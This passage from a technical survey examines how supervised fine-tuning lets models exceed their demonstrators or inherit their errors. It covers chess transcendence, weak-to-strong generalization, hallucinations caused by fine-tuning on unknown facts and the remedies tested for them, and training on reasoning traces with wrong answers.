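A low temperature works like a vote among the demonstrators, because it shifts probability toward the most common answer. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. If only 20 percent of demonstrators are right and the others split evenly over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 2 percent, and greedy decoding always picks the correct one.

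The vote can fail on answers longer than one token, because greedy decoding picks each token separately. Suppose demonstrators are asked for the capital of Australia, and 30 percent write "Canberra", 25 percent write "It's Canberra" and 45 percent write "Sydney". Most name the right city, but the most common first token is "Sydney", so greedy decoding gives the wrong answer. Most fine-tuning prompts also come with a single answer, so the votes usually have to come from similar questions, which helps only to the extent that the model treats those questions alike.

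### Chess models trained on weaker players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define the term as a model scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its data. They prove that plain sampling can't achieve this if all the experts answer the same mix of questions, because the model's accuracy is then the average of theirs. Experts who are right 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, for example, produce a model that is right 60 percent of the time. Sampling at a low temperature removes this limit whenever the most common answer is right more often than the best expert. Even a single expert is enough if that expert's mistakes are random. However, the proofs assume unlimited data, and Sriraman and colleagues showed that the amount needed for long answers can be impractically large.

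To test the theory, they trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on chess games from a database of about a billion games played on the site Lichess. The training games were limited to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, and were given neither the board position nor the rules. Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

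At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, while the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. The researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the model with a cap of 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent on average, and the improvement was concentrated in a small share of positions. This fits the idea of scattered errors, in which a weak player often plays reasonably until making one serious blunder that other players at the same level would mostly have avoided.

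Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves did vary less in the datasets with higher caps. But this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions, which are nearly all unique. The first two models also finished near 1500, so the results could instead reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

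### Demonstrators with different expertise

Facts allow a cleaner test than chess, because researchers can control who is wrong about what. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a network of facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly generated false belief about each of the others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 experts, each of whom was right about 20 percent of the facts. With greedy decoding, the model completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

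As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote may not help. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose that on every legal question 90 percent of lawyers are right, while all doctors and the remaining lawyers give the same wrong answer, and the reverse holds in medicine. If both professions write equally often about each subject, 45 percent of the answers are right, as in the table above, and greedy decoding always fails. If each profession writes 80 percent of the answers in its own field, 72 percent are right. Greedy decoding then always succeeds, and even plain sampling beats a typical lawyer or doctor, who is right 45 percent of the time across both subjects. Zhang and colleagues' limit on plain sampling doesn't apply here, since the experts no longer answer the same mix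 of questions.

In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own topics. The conditions were favourable, however, because even at the loosest setting an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a fully known topic as one from an unknown topic.

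They also tested questions that required one fact from each of two experts. A larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on which names occur together. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60 percent correctly.

### A strong model with a weak supervisor

A single demonstrator with systematic errors offers no vote, but a model that learned enough about the task in pretraining may still do better than that demonstrator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of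 the larger model on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In a side experiment on image classification, the weak supervisor's accuracy was 56.6 percent. A classifier built on a stronger model's features reached 64.2 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the classifier trained on correct labels, or about 42 percent.

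The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers each, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. Students recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

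Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels mainly point the student to a task it already represents well. They strengthened this effect with a "confidence loss", which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current best guess, so the student can keep a confident answer that differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

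Later work confirms the basic effect but not the size of the improvements. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, which is weak evidence of a general benefit. Removing the 10% of the data where a classifier most disagreed with the labels did not help overall. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence loss at comparable model sizes.

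In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked with newer open models at Anthropic. Most established methods recovered about 20 percent of the gap, and two researchers reached at most 23 percent on chat preferences after a week of tuning. A team of Claude agents then searched for better methods and reached 97 percent. The methods described in detail rely heavily on the strong model's own internal signals to reweight, correct or select the weak labels, so they do much more than imitate those labels. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring against the correct answers as often as they liked, so correct labels guided the search. Their best method carried over to maths and coding tasks. Another, tried at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

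### Which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

The students in these experiments did copy their supervisors' errors. On a task with two possible answers, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor only when the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain cross-entropy often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that. Some of this extra agreement may come from questions that are hard for both models. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes.

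Burns and colleagues isolated the role of errors by creating sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. The student could become much more accurate than its labels when they were flipped at random, but it quickly learned the errors when the flipped labels were those of the longest prompts. In another test, they made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt. Students trained with plain cross-entropy then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks. Labels of the same accuracy can therefore produce a student that outperforms its supervisor or one that doesn't, depending on how easily the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes.

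Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this for a simple case, a linear model trained with squared error on a fixed set of features. If $e$ is the supervisor's error, then

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert P e \rVert^2$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $e$ that the student's features can express, and $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can express and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, another linear analysis from 2026, similarly finds that the student copies the teacher's errors on the concepts it learns and strongly dampens them elsewhere.

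Other theoretical work describes ways a student can outperform its teacher. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that stronger or better-suited regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, can compensate for a teacher that fits its own data too closely. A student can also learn a task's easy features from the teacher and use its own pretraining for the hard ones. But collecting more weak labels doesn't fix systematic errors. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model trained on biased labels doesn't converge on the truth.

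A developer may not be able to tell whether a trained model is better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different correct answers. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. A developer cannot distinguish the two cases with any amount of unlabelled data, but can with some correct labels. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on how much the available information leaves open, not on the number of features the student uses.

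### Shared patterns come first, individual errors later

Stopping training early can also keep a student from copying errors. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) trained image classifiers on data with some labels replaced at random. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised individual examples.

A trained model can outperform its demonstrators because correct labels can outweigh randomly scattered errors in the gradient on the logits. Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions share a feature that indicates "yes", but 20 of them, chosen at random, are wrongly labelled "no". If the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the 80 correct labels each push the logit for "yes" up by 0.5, for a total of 40, and the 20 wrong labels push it down by a total of 10. The model therefore learns "yes", even for the mislabelled questions.

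At a probability of 0.8, both totals are 16, and the shared feature can't lower the loss further. The model can now improve only by telling individual questions apart. Each wrong label pushes with a strength of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for each correct label, so the errors dominate what the model learns next. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the same two phases occur in a simple linear classifier, which eventually memorises every wrong label.

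Repeated passes over the data, called epochs, can therefore undo the benefit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study, describes the same growing imbalance between correct and wrong labels and concludes that a student trained too long on weak labels may start to forget what it had learned correctly. In the simulations of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a well-pretrained student quickly became more accurate than its supervisor, but with too many training steps its error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level. A poorly pretrained student never overtook the supervisor.

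Systematic errors can do damage even sooner, because they also form a pattern that the student can learn. When Burns and colleagues trained students on preferences with a large gap between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were learning what kind of mistake the supervisor makes rather than memorising individual labels through repetition.

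Stopping training at the right point would help, but finding that point requires correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels captured only about a third of that gain.

Experiments with randomly flipped labels probably make early stopping look more effective than it would be on human demonstrations. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling errors on two sets of small photographs with artificial errors at the same rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading images. These studies concern classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A similar problem could arise with written answers when one model writes most of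 the demonstrations, because it would repeat the same mistakes in many of them and the student could learn those mistakes as a pattern from the start.

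## Correct answers that the model has no basis for

A true demonstration can make a model less truthful if pretraining gave the model no basis for the answer. For example, a demonstration might say that a village library opened in 1931, according to the parish records. John Schulman of OpenAI described the danger in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, and Goldberg wrote up the argument and extended it. Later experiments confirm that training on unfamiliar facts can do harm, but much of the harm they measured seems to arise in a way the original argument didn't anticipate.

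### How true answers could teach invention

The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as what commonly causes flu. Goldberg leaves out tasks based on a text in the prompt, such as summaries, and creative writing, where invention is welcome. For questions from memory, the reasoning has four steps:

- Developers want the model to answer if it knows the answer and to admit ignorance if it doesn't, but they can't see what the model knows.
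- Fine-tuning rewards the demonstrated answer either way.
- If the model knows the answer, training teaches it to draw on its knowledge, and this should carry over to similar questions.
- If the model doesn't know the answer, as with the library, it either memorises it, which Goldberg considers harmless, or learns a habit of answering without any basis, which carries over to other questions.

Goldberg concludes that imitation alone can't teach a model to be truthful, so training must also score the model's own answers. He calls the argument provable, but only the second step follows from the loss function. The other steps are claims about what developers can measure and how networks generalise, and experiments can test them.

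To illustrate the fourth step, suppose demonstrators look up the opening years of 1,000 village libraries, spread evenly from 1900 to 1949, and the model knows nothing about any of these libraries. For a library outside the training data, the model's best prediction is the demonstrators' frequencies, so it gives each year a probability of 0.02. A sampled answer, such as "The library opened in 1931", is then right one time in 50 but reads just like an answer from someone who had checked. "I don't know" gets a probability of zero, because no demonstrator wrote it. If the records for 30 of the libraries had been missing and the demonstrators had written "I don't know" for those, the model would learn to write it 3 percent of the time, a rate set by the missing records rather than by what the model knows.

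The same problem arises whenever a demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks. Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the answer and $h$ the hidden information, such as an entry in the parish records. A perfect imitator that sees only the prompt gives the answer the probability

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then answering as if the guess were an observed fact, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. A difference in skill can cause the same mismatch as a difference in knowledge. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely.

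A model that knows more than its demonstrator has the opposite problem. Goldberg points out that a base model trained on GPT's answers may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because GPT declined them.

### The objection from InstructGPT

A reader who commented on Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's own results suggested the opposite. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. According to the reader, a figure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows that models trained with SFT alone hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that also went through reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the figure pools models of several sizes, and that SFT alone gave the best result only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters,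 and by a small margin.

The paper's hallucination rates are for "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a text, in which the output should contain no information that is missing from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time on these tasks, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Goldberg leaves these text-based tasks out of his argument. The model always has a basis for a good summary, because the text is in its prompt, so demonstrations of good summaries teach it to keep to the text. The results refute any claim that SFT increases every kind of hallucination, but they don't cover questions that a model must answer from memory, and the paper notes that InstructGPT still makes up facts.

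### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The argument's first step, that developers can't see what a model knows, turned out to be too strong. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) estimated what a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family knew before fine-tuning by asking it questions derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They used these 170 answers to assign the fact to one of four categories.

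| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never correct, but some random samples are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
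| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The procedure took more than 15 million model runs for the whole dataset, so the obstacle is the amount of computation, at least for questions with short answers. For long answers, developers would also need a way to compare each sample with the reference text.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of facts the model didn't know. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. They call a wrong answer a "hallucination" only if the model knew the right answer before fine-tuning.

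The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at this point, removing the unknown examples from the data hardly changed test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every answer in its training data. Models trained on the known examples alone were then more accurate than models trained on the full sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

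Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear regression. If $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set, then

$$\text{test accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

in percentage points. If half of a dataset is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. With such a dataset, accuracy did fall from 43.0 percent with early stopping to 38.8 percent after 50 passes, though the regression was fitted to these same runs, among others.

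They also trained on sets drawn from a single category and compared them with a set that had the natural mix of all four.

| Training set | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

With equally long training, the gap between the natural mix and the unknown facts is 16 percentage points after 50 passes and 6 points with early stopping. Comparing 43.5 percent with 25.8 percent would exaggerate the effect of unknown facts, because the first figure comes from the natural mix with early stopping and the second from unknown facts after 50 passes.

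Overall accuracy understates how much the model lost, because the model could never have answered about a third of the test questions. On highly known test questions, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6 percent with early stopping and 55.8 percent after 50 passes over the training data.

The best training facts were those the model partly knew. Training on them raised accuracy on similar test questions to 69.9 percent, versus 60.1 percent after training on highly known facts, and hardly lowered accuracy on highly known questions. A developer who kept only the facts a model knows perfectly would therefore lose some accuracy.

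These results contradict Goldberg's view that memorising an unknown answer is harmless, because the damage appeared while the model was memorising. Learning unknown answers to questions such as "Where is X located?" also lowered accuracy on seven types of question absent from training, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis, as Schulman had argued. However, they tested only one model, and a drop in accuracy on known facts could have other causes.

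### Interference between similar names

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They attribute most of the damage to interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. They use nearly the same narrow definition of hallucination as the earlier study.

In one experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country of a place or the language of a book. Its accuracy on other highly known facts reached 93 percent in the first one or two passes through the data, as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96 percent. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to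 12 points below counterparts trained only on known facts, and lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less firmly. However, training the small model only on highly known facts reduced its accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained parts of the network separately. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned 1 percent of the unknown facts and still scored 93 percent on the test facts. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94 percent of the unknown facts and its test accuracy fell to 78 percent, the same as with full training. The paper is inconsistent about how widely this works, because according to an appendix, training all the attention layers isn't restrictive enough and developers should update only one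 type of attention matrix.

In these experiments, updating the model's knowledge caused the harm. A commenter on Goldberg's essay had argued instead that fine-tuning is dangerous only when it changes a few layers, because training the whole network would update the model's knowledge along with its answers.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model which countries fictional places were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, countries and training procedure were the same in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts.

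Training on a million facts about name-like places lowered the model's score on the known facts by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. When the researchers paired a million name-like places with invented names or random labels instead of real countries, the score still fell by 38 to 41 points.

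In a finer comparison with 10,000 new facts, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic-sounding place name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
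| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The experiment is strong evidence against the storage explanation, since a million identifiers need about as much storage as a million names. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit, because a network can easily distinguish a random identifier from a place name. It might learn to guess for identifiers and still use what it has learned about real places. A habit learned from places with realistic names would spread to real ones more easily, and the losses would show the same pattern.

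Measurements inside the network support interference more directly. Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's representations of real places before and during training, using a measure based on cosine similarity. The representations shifted by about 5 percent while the model learned the question format. The shift then stayed at that level if the new facts used identifiers, but grew to about 11 percent if they used name-like places.

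### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector $k$, its internal representation, and each country $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The network's score for a country is high when the stored associations link the two. To a first approximation, a training step on a new place with country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

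$$\Delta s_y = \eta \,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The angle brackets denote dot products, which measure how far two vectors point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises Greece's score for Milan in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. Training on an identifier produces an equally large update towards Greece, but the identifier overlaps little with Milan, so Greece's score for Milan rises only slightly. The formula has the same structure as the one for the spread of a false answer, with $\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$ as the kernel.

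Training on many new facts shifts the model's scores for Milan's country in different directions, and most of these shifts cancel. The typical size of the remaining shift grows with $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when this shift exceeds Italy's lead over the next country, so facts the model holds more confidently should survive longer. That fits the larger losses on facts that the models had known less firmly.

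The theory predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but if the table's similarities stand for the overlaps, it doesn't fit the comparison across different numbers of facts. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 have an $S$ of at least 200,000, while the $S$ of 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do far more damage, yet they cause a loss of at most 4 points, and the name-like places cause a loss of 10.3. Raw similarity probably includes a component common to all inputs, which would overstate the overlap that matters. Kaplan and colleagues call their theory qualitative and claim only that it predicts which facts do more harm than others.

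### Lost facts or lost access

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still have the information. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They taught a model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning and kept the other 1,000 as a source of unfamiliar facts. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as field of study, were unfamiliar, accuracy on familiar facts about that attribute fell by more than half.

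They then trained a model on unfamiliar facts first and familiar ones last. The familiar facts made up 20 percent of all the training examples, and adding them brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. They didn't include the test facts, and they improved accuracy even for attributes they didn't cover. The model therefore can't have just relearned the answers, so much of the earlier drop in accuracy must have come from losing access to facts it still stored.

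Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention. Models trained on unfamiliar facts attended less to the person's name in the question, and the drop in attention was larger where accuracy fell further. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, accuracy recovered on questions about the unfamiliar attribute and on real-world questions from Wikidata. But attention to the names fell even further on the Wikidata questions, so reduced attention can't explain all of the errors.

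They also found that errors spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. Training on an unfamiliar reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6 percent on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by 6.7 percent on tasks with different wording and the same meaning. This could help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage on unrelated types of question, since their questions were all short and similar in form. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording constant and varied only the names, so their results are compatible with these. Both sets of results suggest that new facts do the most damage on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

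### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy of it. They then continued training on known and unknown facts with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

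The second term is the KL divergence from the saved copy's token probabilities to those of the model in training, averaged over the tokens.

This doesn't stop the model from learning. Suppose the saved copy, asked for Bergadena's country, gives Italy a probability of 0.4 and Greece 0.1, and the demonstrated answer is Greece. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss is lowest when the model's distribution is the average of the demonstration's and the copy's, so Greece gets $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ and Italy 0.2. The demonstrated answer always gets at least half of the probability, so greedy decoding produces it, and the other countries keep their relative order. The experiments used a temperature of 0.5 in the second term, which changes these numbers but still leaves the demonstrated answer with more than half.

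With self-distillation, the model learned 93.4 percent of the unknown facts, slightly fewer than the 94.6 percent it learned with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the known test facts was 90.8 percent instead of 78.0 percent. Four methods that limit changes to the weights reached only 80 to 83 percent. Applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probabilities worked nearly as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. The benefit therefore comes from preserving the probabilities of plausible competing answers.

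The effect was smaller on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions with answers, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well before training. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points from the base model's, or about six questions, while self-distillation raised it by 3.1. They ended 7.4 and 1.7 points, respectively, below the highest accuracy in any run, which ordinary fine-tuning had reached partway through training. In a preference test, there was no clear difference in the quality of the answers.

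Self-distillation keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, so it should also preserve that version's faults. If the earlier version already makes up answers about village libraries, the extra loss term does not train the model to stop.

### Questions the model never could answer

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that interference matters more than a copied habit of answering, based on the loss of facts that the model once knew. Schulman's argument also covers facts that the model never knew, and wrong answers about those can be explained without interference. Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't extend to questions about those facts, and other evidence supports Schulman on them.

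Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a dataset in which half the examples were unknown to the base model. The fine-tuned model gave a definite answer to every test question, including the third that the base model had known nothing about. When they trained on one category of example at a time, accuracy on unknown questions never rose above 3.2 percent. The model must therefore have made up nearly all its answers to the unknown third.

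Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that such answers reflect a single "blind guess", which the model learns for all unfamiliar examples because it can't connect their questions with their answers. Under cross-entropy, the best blind guess is the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar examples. In the library example, this is the even spread of years from 1900 to 1949.

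They tested this by training Meta's Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second set had the same familiar questions, but the answers to its unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both trained models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached a quarter for each letter, and the second's approached one half each for B and C.

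In longer answers, this shows up as false details. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on plot summaries and asked it about *Sam and Friends*, a TV puppet show. The model wrote about a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. As films and books became more obscure, the model gave about as much detail, but more of it was false. On average, only 45 percent of the facts in its plot summaries were true, as were 47 percent of the facts in biographies written by a similarly trained model.

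These experiments show that the answers attached to unfamiliar questions control what a fine-tuned model does when it lacks knowledge. They don't show that it invents more than its base model would, because they only compare fine-tuned models with one another. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" replies on random questions, the model gave that reply equally often whether or not it knew the answer. Goldberg's conclusion that truthfulness requires more than imitation therefore depends on the first step of his argument. If developers can estimate what a model knows, they can write ordinary SFT demonstrations that teach it to admit ignorance.

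Removing the unknown examples would protect the model's existing knowledge, but it wouldn't teach the model to abstain, because every remaining question would have a definite answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead relabelled the unknown examples "I don't know" in their dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The table gives the results as shares of all test questions, calculated from their figures.

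| Answers to unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also reduced correct answers by 4 to 7 points. The relabelled model would therefore rank lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

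Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading is a main reason why hallucination persists. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a model with a probability $p$ of being right gains from answering only if

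$$p - (1 - p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Even a penalty of one point would reverse the ranking in the table. With that penalty and early stopping, the relabelled model would score about 14 points per 100 questions and the original model about −14.

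## Reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer

Several research groups have fine-tuned models only on reasoning traces with wrong final answers, and the models became better at solving problems. They improved even though training on such traces also makes the errors in them more probable, which is the apparent justification for discarding them. The improvement varies a great deal between tasks, and some kinds of faulty trace make a model worse.

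### Students trained only on failed solutions

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares correct and incorrect traces from the same source. The researchers drew 3,000 maths problems at random from a public collection and had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each. A program checked the final answers and sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of each student model on the correct and the incorrect set, for three passes over the data. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks after training with cross-entropy.

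| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second series with a different loss function, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces, and improved 94.7 percent as much. The difference was largest for the Llama model, which, with cross-entropy, gained 9.2 points from incorrect traces and 11.7 from correct ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, each student's average differed by less than two points between the two training sets. Results were similar when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 12B.

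The students even improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1 percent of them before training, 36.4 percent after training on correct traces, and 34.6 percent after training on incorrect ones. If training had minimized the loss on each incorrect trace, the model would have reproduced the wrong solutions, so three passes over the data evidently don't bring the loss near its minimum.

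Yu and colleagues also let each model attempt every benchmark problem 16 times and measured the share it solved at least once. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this share was 50.5 percent before training, 57.5 percent after training on correct traces and 56.1 percent after training on incorrect ones. Its accuracy per attempt nearly quadrupled after either kind of training. These results suggest that the base model could already reach many of the right answers but rarely did, and that training mainly made it reach them more often.

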